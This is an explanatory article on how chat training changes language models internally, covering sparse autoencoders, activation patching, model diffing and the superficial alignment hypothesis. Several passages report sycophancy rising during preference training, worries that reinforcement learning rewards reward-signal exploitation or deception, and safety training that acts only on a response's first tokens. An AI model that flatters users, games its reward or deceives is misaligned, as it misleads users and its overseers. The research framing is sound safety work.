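# How chat training changes a language model internally: comparing base and chat models

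## What are base and chat models, and what does comparing them internally involve?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short units called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the network's billions of weights until it assigns high probability to the actual next token across a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. In the second phase, they train the same network further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests, which produces a chat model. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, makes the same distinction but uses "instruct" for "chat" and "post-training" for "chat training".

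Given the prompt "What is the capital of Peru?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile? What is the capital of Bolivia?", because such questions often appear in lists of quiz questions on the web. A chat model replies that the capital is Lima, and stops. The base model has also learned this fact, since it will very probably continue "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima". Chat training has changed what kind of text the network predicts after a question, and an internal comparison looks for the changes in the network's computation that cause this.

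### The stages of chat training

Chat training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts $x$ with good responses $y$ and train the model to lower $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the response given the prompt. This is the same objective as in pretraining, applied to different data. The dialogues include special template tokens that mark whose turn it is.

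Preference training works from comparisons: a person, or another model, sees two answers and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then change the language model's weights so that its own answers earn higher predicted reward. They also hold it near a reference model, usually the one that the previous stage produced. With $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the tether, training maximises

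$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another: $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$. Suppose that after the Peru question a chat model assigns probability 0.9 to "Lima" and 0.1 to "What", while the base model assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the chat model's distribution from the base model's is then $0.9\ln 4.5 + 0.1\ln 0.125 \approx 1.15$. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. The order matters, since swapping the two models gives about 1.36.

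Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. According to *Value Drifts* (2025), it treats $\beta \log\,(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and training widens the gap in that quantity between the preferred answer and the rejected one. If the preferred answer has become twice as likely as under the reference model and the rejected one half as likely, the gap is $\beta \ln 4$. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO also generates no new answers during training, which saves developers part of the work that RLHF requires.

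A third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the judge with a program that scores the model's answers, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check for a sum. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and the third stage as teaching judgment.

Real pipelines run several training stages in sequence. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models, both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then training with verifiable rewards. OLMo 3's DPO stage uses 260,000 preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gives in to a user's opinion after each stage. The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed high through the next one. Comparing only the base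 model with the final chat model combines the effects of all the stages, so it can't show which stage caused a given change. The penalty that keeps a model close to a reference model may not directly limit its distance from the base model either. For a pipeline that runs DPO before RLHF, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the DPO model as the reference for RLHF, so the penalty limits how far the model moves from the DPO model.

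### Activations, directions and superposition

Inside the network each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. A layer has two parts: attention, which mostly moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

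$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The value of this vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used repeatedly in this research, each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers.

Single numbers in that list seldom mean anything by themselves. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so a concept can lie along any direction, given by a fixed vector $\phi$. The dot product of $\phi$ with the activation measures how strongly the concept is present. If $(0.6, 0.8)$ were the direction for "this text is in French", the activation $(3, 4)$ would score 5 on it and $(4, -3)$ would score 0. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds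 in some settings, and lists counterexamples in which a model spreads a concept over a curved surface or several interacting subspaces.

A model seems to need many more concepts than it has dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart. These directions interfere with each other, so an activation of strength 1 along one has a component of −0.5 along each of the others. In thousands of dimensions, a huge number of directions can be nearly perpendicular, and the interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once. Representing more concepts than dimensions in this way is called superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Its main symptom, single neurons that respond to unrelated things, can also arise in networks with no more concepts than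 neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, a researcher can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for that purpose, which researchers train on activations they have saved from the language model. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each entry (latent) in a learned dictionary. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's decoder vector and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat h$:

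$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}\, z .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the decoder vectors. Training lowers a loss with two terms,

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| ,$$

the first for reconstruction error and the second, the sparsity penalty (an "L1" penalty), to keep most strengths at zero. The dictionary is larger than the activation: with eight latents per dimension, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B would have 18,432.

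As a toy example, let the decoder vectors be the three directions at 120 degrees, $d_1=(1,\,0)$, $d_2=(-0.5,\,0.866)$ and $d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.866)$. Let the encoder use the same vectors with zero bias, and set $\lambda = 0.1$. The activation $(-1,\,1.732)$ has dot products −1, 2 and −1 with these vectors, so ReLU leaves the strengths $(0, 2, 0)$. The reconstruction, $2d_2$, is exact, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.2. An activation that mixes two concepts, $2d_1 + d_2 = (1.5,\,0.866)$, has dot products 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The encoder therefore gives the first concept a strength of 1.5 instead of 2 and misses the second. The squared error is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.15, for a loss of 0.90. Two dimensions are an extreme case, but this kind of interference is one reason an SAE never reconstructs real activations perfectly.

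The penalty also pushes the SAE to underestimate the strength of concepts that are present, which is called the shrinkage effect. For example, if $\lambda$ is raised to 1, giving the earlier activation $2d_2$ its true strength of 2 produces a loss of 2, while giving it a strength of 1.5 produces a loss of only $0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75$. Developers fix the length of the decoder vectors at 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty simply by halving every strength and doubling every decoder vector. Newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths.

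Researchers have to infer what a latent stands for from the texts that activate it most strongly. They may label a latent "apology" because it fires on apologies in a chat model, but the label is a guess and does not show that the model uses the latent for anything.

### Patching and steering

Researchers test whether an activation matters by changing it and measuring the effect on the output. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run of the model with one from another run, then let the rest of the computation proceed. For example, the two prompts might be "The capital of Peru is" and "The capital of Chile is", and the measure might be the score for "Lima" minus the score for "Santiago". If this difference is 5 on the first prompt and falls to −3 when the activation at "Peru" is replaced with the one at "Chile", the patch has an effect of 8, and that activation carried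 the identity of the country. The replacement can also come from a different model. When researchers put the chat model's activations at some layer into the base model, the shift in the output shows how much of the chat model's behaviour has formed by that layer.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activation $h$ instead of replacing the whole vector, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is a difference of means. If activations average $(3, 1)$ on friendly replies and $(1, 1)$ on curt ones, then $v = (2, 0)$, and adding it should make the model's replies friendlier. If it does, that is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model represents friendliness only along that direction, because other directions might steer just as well.

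### Why the two models line up

Two networks trained from different random starts are hard to compare internally. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so the networks can hold the same information along quite different directions, and the seventeenth number in one does not correspond to the seventeenth in the other. Earlier researchers therefore used similarity scores that ignore rotations, or trained a translation layer to connect one network to another.

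A base model and its chat version avoid most of this trouble. They have the same architecture, so each layer in one has a counterpart of the same width in the other. They also share their starting weights. Before chat training they are the same network, so any later difference between their activations on the same text comes from the training. Both models must process the same text because an activation depends on all the tokens up to that point, so the researcher feeds one fixed text through both and lets neither write anything. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, collecting activations at layer 13, the middle of the network, on a mixture of web pages and chats. This gives two vectors for each token, and subtracting the base vector from the chat vector gives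 the change. If the base activation is $(1.0,\,0.2)$ and the chat activation is $(1.1,\,1.5)$, the change is $(0.1,\,1.3)$, nearly all of it along the second axis.

A comparison can reveal only the changes that show up on the text the researcher chooses. If a change appears only on dangerous requests, even millions of tokens of encyclopedia articles will not reveal it. Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that represents a concept, even though the two models share a starting point. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot currently tell a rotated concept from a new one. They count a difference as real if only one model has a feature, or if both have it but use it differently.

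### Where model diffing came from, and why

The search for such differences is called model diffing, after the "diff" that shows programmers which lines of a program have changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, a member of that team, pitched it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. He also co-wrote the 2024 note, so this history is a first-hand account from one side, though the note mentions that Roger Grosse arrived at the idea independently in unpublished work. The same note introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for both models.

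Researchers compare base and chat models for two reasons. The first is that the change should be smaller than the model, and so easier to understand. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* likens this to reading a series of small diffs instead of a million-line program. The second is that unwanted behaviour often enters during fine-tuning, as when sycophancy jumped at OLMo 3's DPO stage. Minder and colleagues also worry that long reinforcement learning could reward a model for exploiting its reward signal or deceiving people. Base models can produce flattery too, because they trained on plenty of it, so fine-tuning may change how often a behaviour appears and on which prompts, rather than introduce it. That difference would still be worth finding. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) adds that benchmarks can test only for risks somebody has already thought of,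 whereas a comparison may reveal others.

Most model diffing so far has looked inside the models, but Google DeepMind notes that methods using only the two models' outputs can be competitive. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues describe, a language model that summarised differences between two models' responses matched an SAE-based method on many dimensions and found more abstract differences in behaviour. The reason to use internal methods is therefore to find what output comparisons may miss, such as the mechanism behind a difference or a change that does not appear in the sampled outputs.

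Studying only what fine-tuning changed should take less work than studying the whole chat model, but this assumes that the changes are limited. Minder and colleagues expect them to be, because fine-tuning uses far less computing power than pretraining. Lindsey and colleagues say more tentatively that early findings "offer hope" of a small set of changes, since fine-tuned models seem to keep most of the base model's structure. But developers choose what share of computing power goes into fine-tuning, and the effects of a small change in the weights can grow, because each layer's altered output feeds all the layers after it. Many researchers have also supposed that fine-tuning mainly redirects abilities the base model already had, but when Minder and colleagues reviewed that work in 2025, they judged that conclusive evidence was still missing.

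## Where in a text do base and chat models behave differently?

Before looking for an internal cause, a researcher needs to know where in a text the base and chat models' predictions differ. Researchers usually find this by giving both models the same finished text, such as a question with its answer, and computing the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at every token.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "Sure", "Lima" and "What", and the text is the question about Peru's capital followed by the answer "Sure Lima".

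| Next word after | Model | "Sure" | "Lima" | "What" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the question | chat | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| the question | base | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "Sure" | chat | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "Sure" | base | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The divergence of the chat model from the base model is $0.7\ln 7 + 0.2\ln 1 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{7} \approx 1.17$ at the first position and about 0.02 at the second. The models differ in how they begin the answer, but once "Sure" is in the context, the base model gives "Lima" almost as high a probability as the chat model does.

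The separate terms of the sum show which words cause the divergence. In a preliminary two-week project on Gemma 2 2B, Jacob and Santiago ranked words by $p_{\text{chat}}\ln(p_{\text{chat}}/p_{\text{base}})$ to find those the chat model favours, and swapped the models in the formula to find those it avoids. In the toy case, "Sure" is the most favoured word and "What" the most avoided. In a real case, the chat model was declining an inappropriate translation request and produced "you" where the base model gave 99% probability to a quotation mark. The base model translated the phrase in 92% of samples when it continued from the quotation mark and in 71% when it continued from "you", so that one token clearly accounted for only part of the refusal.

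### A few tokens, most of them early

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had chat models answer 1,000 queries, always taking the most probable token, and then checked how highly the base model ranked each token. On average, the base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, between 5 and 8% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words like "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember", which set a tone or introduce a caution. In one answer, the key word, "Chihuahua", and most of the facts about the dog's size came at positions where the models agreed. The KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions fell as the response went on.

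Matching ranks can hide a large change, since a token can rank first in both models with a probability of 0.3 in one and 0.99 in the other. Also, by the tenth token the base model is continuing nine tokens that the chat model chose, which already show that a polite, helpful answer is under way. Low divergence late in the text therefore means that the base model can continue such an answer, but doesn't establish that it would have written one itself.

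*Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis on other model pairs, including Llama 2 at 70 billion parameters, and found that the base and chat models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. On this evidence, chat training mostly changes which continuation the model favors where pretraining left several plausible.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a third model and measured how much the base and chat models' predictions diverged along those answers, for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model's predictions are close to the base model's. The researchers also found that starting the Llama 2 base model's reply with "I apologize,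 but I cannot" reduced the share of requests it answered harmfully from 68.6% to 2.1%.

Qi and colleagues attribute the larger changes in early predictions to the training data. People who write example refusals do not begin them with a harmful paragraph. Once a model has learned to refuse immediately, it rarely produces such a paragraph, so reinforcement learning rarely penalises one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. If the opening of a response largely determines what follows, the gradient of the later predictions with respect to the weights is small, so training mainly changes the early predictions.

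Later work supports the early peak but limits how far it generalises. Using 512 chats and Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that divergence was more than three times as high over tokens 2 to 10 of a response as over the full response. They fed the base model's layer-13 activations into the chat model's remaining layers, so their figure covers only the part of the output difference that has formed by the middle of the network.

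*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. It measured the differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from the midpoint between the two distributions and runs from 0 to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. (The first position in the toy example scores 0.25.) On competition mathematics, more than 83% of positions showed almost no change under one training recipe and more than 98% under a stricter one. The average divergence was highest at the start of the response and rose slightly again at the end, though large differences appeared anywhere in individual responses. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed more positions and raised the divergence throughout the response, though it was still highest at the start. The sparse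 pattern is therefore not a general property of fine-tuning. These models were trained for mathematics rather than chat, so the numbers may not apply to a full chat pipeline.

The early concentration that Qi and colleagues found depends on how developers train for safety, and safety training can also act further into the text. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer, and the divergence then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and reports that the divergence stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low in responses to general ones.

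### Does chat training teach only style?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that chat training teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their evidence was LIMA, a model that became a strong assistant after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples.

The token counts from Lin and colleagues fit this hypothesis, and so does their second experiment. They put a system prompt and three carefully written sample answers, 1,011 tokens in all, in front of each query to the base models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, against 4.44 for its official chat version. Llama 2 70B also scored slightly higher than its chat version, while Llama 2 7B scored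 slightly lower (4.33 against 4.47). Since no weights changed, the base models must already have been able to produce these answers. However, a good part of the scoring rewards presentation, and Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

One objection is that a stylistic fix closes only part of the gap between base and chat models. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates what it classes as the superficial part of chat training and adds only that to a base model. This was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the modified model still fell short of the chat model on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The KL divergence between the two models also never reached zero.

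A more basic problem is that the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to their importance. In *Sparse but Critical*, the base model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, but wherever the two models' next-token distributions differed by more than a threshold, the token was drawn from the reinforcement-trained model instead. With the stricter recipe, about 38 such tokens per response, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the trained model's own level. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into the trained model's responses lowered its accuracy to 8%. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader, but a word like "However" may seem to be a matter of style and still determine which line of reasoning follows. The same data also give the hypothesis some support. Even where the distributions differed clearly, the trained model's first choice was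 among the base model's top three over 90% of the time under that recipe, so training raised the probability of good continuations that were already plausible under the base model.

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a length in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

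$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to the model. The program may contain a prompt, a set of weight changes or compressed training examples, so evidence of all these kinds goes on one scale. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The hypothesis then says that for many hard tasks a pretrained model makes this length small.

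For some tasks, programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough to get strong results from models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained took far longer programs, typically megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. This is probably the strongest evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis, because gigabytes of adaptation are hard to describe as a choice of format. Critics had earlier made the related point that scores on many tasks keep improving well beyond the first small batch of fine-tuning data. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version, in which pretraining makes the abilities reachable and later training shortens the program needed to reach them.

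### The confound of format

All these comparisons depend on the input text. Chat training puts template tokens around each turn, and the base model has not been trained on them. If the two models diverge just after such a token, the cause may be something learned in chat training, or only that the base model is processing input unlike its training data. Researchers handle this in three main ways.

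| Input | What it holds constant | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template for both | Every token, so predictions and activations pair up | How the base model reacts to tokens it was not trained on |
| Plain text for both | Every token | How the chat model behaves outside its usual format; changes that need the template to appear |
| Same wording, with a template only for the chat model | The request, and roughly how familiar the input is | The effect of the template itself; positions no longer match |

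Minder and colleagues gave both models text that included the chat template. Many of the dictionary entries that their crosscoder assigned only to the chat model fired mainly on template tokens. Much of the chat behaviour may originate at these tokens, but they are also the part of the input least familiar to the base model.

Scores from Lin and colleagues illustrate how much the prompt can matter. The base Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 when they wrapped the query in a simple text template, 1.57 points below its chat version. With the longer prompt, the gap was 0.14. Changing only the base model's input removed more than nine-tenths of the apparent difference, though the longer prompt supplied instructions and examples as well as a format.

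Running each model with and without the chat template would help show how much of the gap between them depends on the template. If a gap of 6 units shrinks to 5 without it, the format explains little, whereas a drop to 1 would suggest that most of the gap depends on the template. Even then, the gap could be a real effect of chat training, because a chat model learns during training to behave like an assistant after the template's tokens.

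### Repetition priming

Base and chat models might also differ in how they use earlier context, which would be harder to dismiss as a difference in style. Ren and Wang (2026) tested for this in *Automatic or Controlled?* using repetition priming, a method from psychology that measures how seeing a word once affects later responses to it. They had seven base models and eight instruct models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, classify 182 nouns as "living" or "nonliving". Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words in between, and the earlier answers stayed in the context. The score was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, and priming was the rise in this score from the first appearance to the fourth. Because the score depends only on the two labels, a tendency to open politely can't directly affect the result.

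Every base model showed strong priming, between 5.04 and 6.89, and the number of intervening words made no significant difference. In Llama 3 8B, repetition raised the odds of the correct label about 980-fold (a rise of 6.89), compared with about eightfold (2.05) in its instruct version. Priming was weaker in all eight instruct models, and in five of them it faded significantly as the gap between repetitions grew, after correction for multiple tests. In two instruct models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, repetition lowered the score.

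Priming was also weaker in the instruct models on a second task, in which models filled in the missing word of a sentence, but it didn't fall below zero in any of those models. The reversal therefore appeared in only two models, on one task. Priming also had no simple relationship with model size. Within the Qwen 2.5 family it was weaker in larger models, but the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 had the strongest priming of all the instruct models on the first task.

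Ren and Wang also looked for a mechanism by switching off ten attention heads (the separate units within attention layers). They chose the heads whose attention to earlier appearances of a word best predicted priming. In the Llama 3 base model, priming fell from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads left it at 6.12. In the instruct version, it barely changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. The base model relies on these heads to turn a repetition into a better answer, and the instruct model seems to depend on them much less. When they replaced the earlier answers with dots, base models kept only about 15% of their priming, so most of the effect depended on those answers being in the text. With the dots, seven of the eight instruct models did worse on repeated words.

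The format confound applies here too, because Ren and Wang gave both kinds of model the same wording but put only the instruct models' prompts in a chat template. The difference persisted across three versions of the wording on Llama 3, so it isn't an accident of phrasing, but it could still be an effect of the template. The study is good evidence that instruct models, as people normally run them, handle repeated information differently from base models. To attribute that difference to changed weights alone, someone would have to run the instruct models without the template.

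## Which internal mechanisms of the base model survive chat training?

In the priming experiment, ten attention heads contributed much to the priming effect in the Llama 3 base model and almost nothing to it in the instruct version. Most other comparisons have found more continuity. Researchers have compared where base and chat models store facts, how they mark a statement as true, and which attention heads determine whether a model follows the prompt or its memory when the two conflict. In each case, much of the base model's mechanism still works after chat training. But a mechanism can survive in one respect and change in another. For example, a chat model might store a fact at the same layer and token as its base model but encode it along a new direction, or encode it identically but give it less influence on the answer.

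### Where the models keep facts

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where models store factual knowledge. They studied the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, plus a version of each trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They tested pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Each prompt begins with four labelled examples so that the model completes "This statement is:" with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They saved the activations from the true statement, then ran the false one many times, each time replacing the activation at a single layer and token with the one from the true run. For each replacement, they recorded $\log\,[P(\text{TRUE})/P(\text{FALSE})]$.

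If a patch raises the probability of "TRUE" from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers that of "FALSE" from 0.9 to 0.1, this score rises from about −2.2 to +2.2. Averaging over many pairs gives a map with one score per layer and token. In both base and chat models, the high scores were at the subject, the object and the last token.

Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the base and instruct maps of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.98 to 0.998. The range was almost the same for the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. One set, with a correlation of 0.998, consisted of facts from the fine-tuning data, so the agreement isn't limited to facts absent from that data. Mistral's correlations were similar, except for −0.08 for the fine-tuned version on negated Spanish translations. That model already gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on the false statements, which left little for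 the patches to correct.

These correlations may make the agreement look closer than it is. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues divided the range of scores into 20 bins and set every score in the lower ten to zero. For example, if 95 of a map's 100 places are zero in both models and the other five score 1 in the base model, the chat model could halve one of those five scores, leave the rest unchanged, and still give a correlation of 0.975. In the Llama maps, the largest difference between base and instruct at any one place was between 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models clearly use the same main sites, but a few sites may differ quite a lot in strength.

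Two models can store facts in the same place but encode them differently, so Du and colleagues also patched activations from each model into the other. The base model's activations almost always restored the right answer in the chat model, but patching in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after chat training, and that chat training adds new ones.

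A small example shows how patching could work better from base to chat than from chat to base. Suppose the base model represents "this is true" with 4 units along a direction $a$, and its later layers read only $a$. The chat model uses 1 unit along $a$ and 3 along a new direction $b$, and its later layers add the two. A patch from base to chat then supplies 4 units, the same total the chat model normally produces, but a patch from chat to base supplies only 1 unit that the base model can read. The order of training makes this asymmetry likely, because the chat model's later layers started out as the base model's, whereas the base model never adapted to the chat model's activations.

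Patching from the chat model into the base model could also fail because it replaces the whole activation, including anything else that chat training put there. Some of that might disturb the base model's later layers even if the fact keeps its old encoding. Du and colleagues also present the cross-model results as heat maps without a success rate, so it is hard to judge how often patching works. The more useful result is that patching from the base model into the chat model works, which suggests that a correction to a fact in the base model would carry over to the chat model. They propose this as an application but did not test it.

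### Truthfulness and confidence

Models also seem to represent whether a statement is true along a single direction. Du and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones. For Llama, they used activations from layer 12 at the last token of each statement. The directions from the base, fine-tuned and instruct versions had high cosine similarity, so they pointed nearly the same way.

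Similar directions could still work differently, so Du and colleagues tested each model's direction on the other models. They first used the direction $t$ to classify statements, with the logistic function of $h \cdot t$ as the probability that a statement with activation $h$ is true. They built each classifier from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the instruct model's activations, the base model's direction classified 80.9 to 98.9% of statements correctly, depending on the test set, compared with 82.5 to 98.8% for the instruct model's own direction. The two accuracies differed by at most 3.8 percentage points on any set.

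They then steered with it. Let $P$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ over a set of false statements, and $\tilde P$ the same average after adding $t$ to the activations. The intervention effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{\tilde P - P}{1 - P},$$

the share of the possible movement towards "TRUE" that the steering achieves. If $P$ starts at −0.8 and rises to 0.64, the effect is $1.44/1.8 = 0.8$. (For true statements, the formula measures movement towards "FALSE".) In the instruct version of Llama, the base model's direction had an effect between 0.66 and 0.90, and the instruct model's own direction between 0.62 and 0.88. The gap was never larger than 0.04 on any set, and on Mistral it was at most 0.02.

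This result is stronger evidence of continuity than the knowledge maps because the chat model's later layers respond to the base model's direction much as they do to the chat model's own. The result covers short, unambiguous statements with only two permitted answers. A chat model could keep this direction and still override it in conversation, for example to agree with a user. The result also doesn't extend to every direction, since the one for refusing harmful requests carried over poorly from base to chat.

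Instruct models tend to be more overconfident than base models, but the suspected mechanism, a group of "entropy neurons" in the last MLP, doesn't change. These neurons adjust how much probability the model gives its top choice without changing the order of the choices. When one makes the residual stream longer along a direction that favours no token, the final normalisation step shrinks everything else. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens might shrink to 2, 1 and 0, lowering the first token's probability from 0.87 to 0.67.

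To find these neurons, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights. Among those they chose the ten with the lowest value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_v\!\left(\frac{u_v \cdot w}{\|u_v\|\,\|w\|}\right),$$

where $w$ is the neuron's output vector and $u_v$ is the vector that produces the score of token $v$. A low variance means that the neuron pushes all tokens about equally. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with very similar weights, and Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. That goes a little further than the measurement. LogitVar and weight size describe what a neuron does when it fires. If earlier layers made the same neurons fire more weakly in the chat model, its confidence would rise and these two numbers would stay the same.

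### Base dictionaries on chat activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a broader test of continuity that doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. Researchers can train an SAE on the base model's activations, run it on the chat model's activations, and measure how well it reconstructs them. The reconstruction should be poor if chat training replaced most of the base model's directions. Kissane and colleagues ran this test in 2024 and, according to a summary by Du and colleagues, found that base-trained SAEs could reconstruct the instruct model's activations. The title of the original post, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, indicates that there were exceptions.

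The result was an early sign that the two models share most of their directions, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still miss important changes. Suppose an SAE has a squared error of 10 on ordinary tokens and 100 on one token in a thousand, where the chat model uses a concept that the base model lacks. The average error rises only from 10 to 10.09. An SAE can also approximate a new direction by combining several old latents, which would make the new direction even harder to detect. And good reconstruction doesn't show whether later layers use those directions in the same way.

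### Reweighted or rewired?

Researchers compare circuits to study how base and chat models use their internal mechanisms. A circuit consists of the attention heads and MLPs that produce a behaviour, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. An edge joins two nodes when the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. If chat training changes a behaviour, it may have strengthened or weakened the same nodes, connected them differently, or moved the computation to other nodes.

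Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) describe two earlier answers in *Rewired or Gated?*. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, which means following where each object is as a text describes changes, and found that fine-tuning enhanced the base model's circuit without replacing it. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied arithmetic and found that the important nodes stayed the same while the edges between them changed. These findings are compatible because a study that compares only nodes can't detect changes in the edges.

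Jain and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning on artificial tasks with exactly defined procedures. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that fine-tuning can adapt existing abilities with limited internal change. For preference training, the best-known case is a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) of a model trained with DPO to avoid toxic language. According to Du and colleagues, the vectors that promote toxic words were still there, and the model had learned to bypass them with small offsets spread over many places.

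As a simplified example, suppose an MLP neuron adds toxic words to the output whenever the dot product of the activation with some vector $k$ is above zero, and on a given prompt the product is 0.5. Preference training could delete the neuron's output, or it could leave the neuron unchanged and make several earlier layers each shift the activation slightly, so that the product falls to −0.1. Either change stops the neuron from adding toxic words on this prompt. In the second case, however, the mechanism survives but is inactive, and a prompt or further training that pushes the product back above zero would bring the toxic words back.

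### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Pandere and colleagues studied a behaviour that chat training might be expected to change directly, which is how a model chooses between an answer in the prompt and a conflicting answer it has stored. They used prompts such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". Earlier work had traced this choice to a small number of attention heads in later layers. "Context heads" raise the score of the answer in the prompt and "memory heads" raise the score of the stored one, though many heads do some of both.

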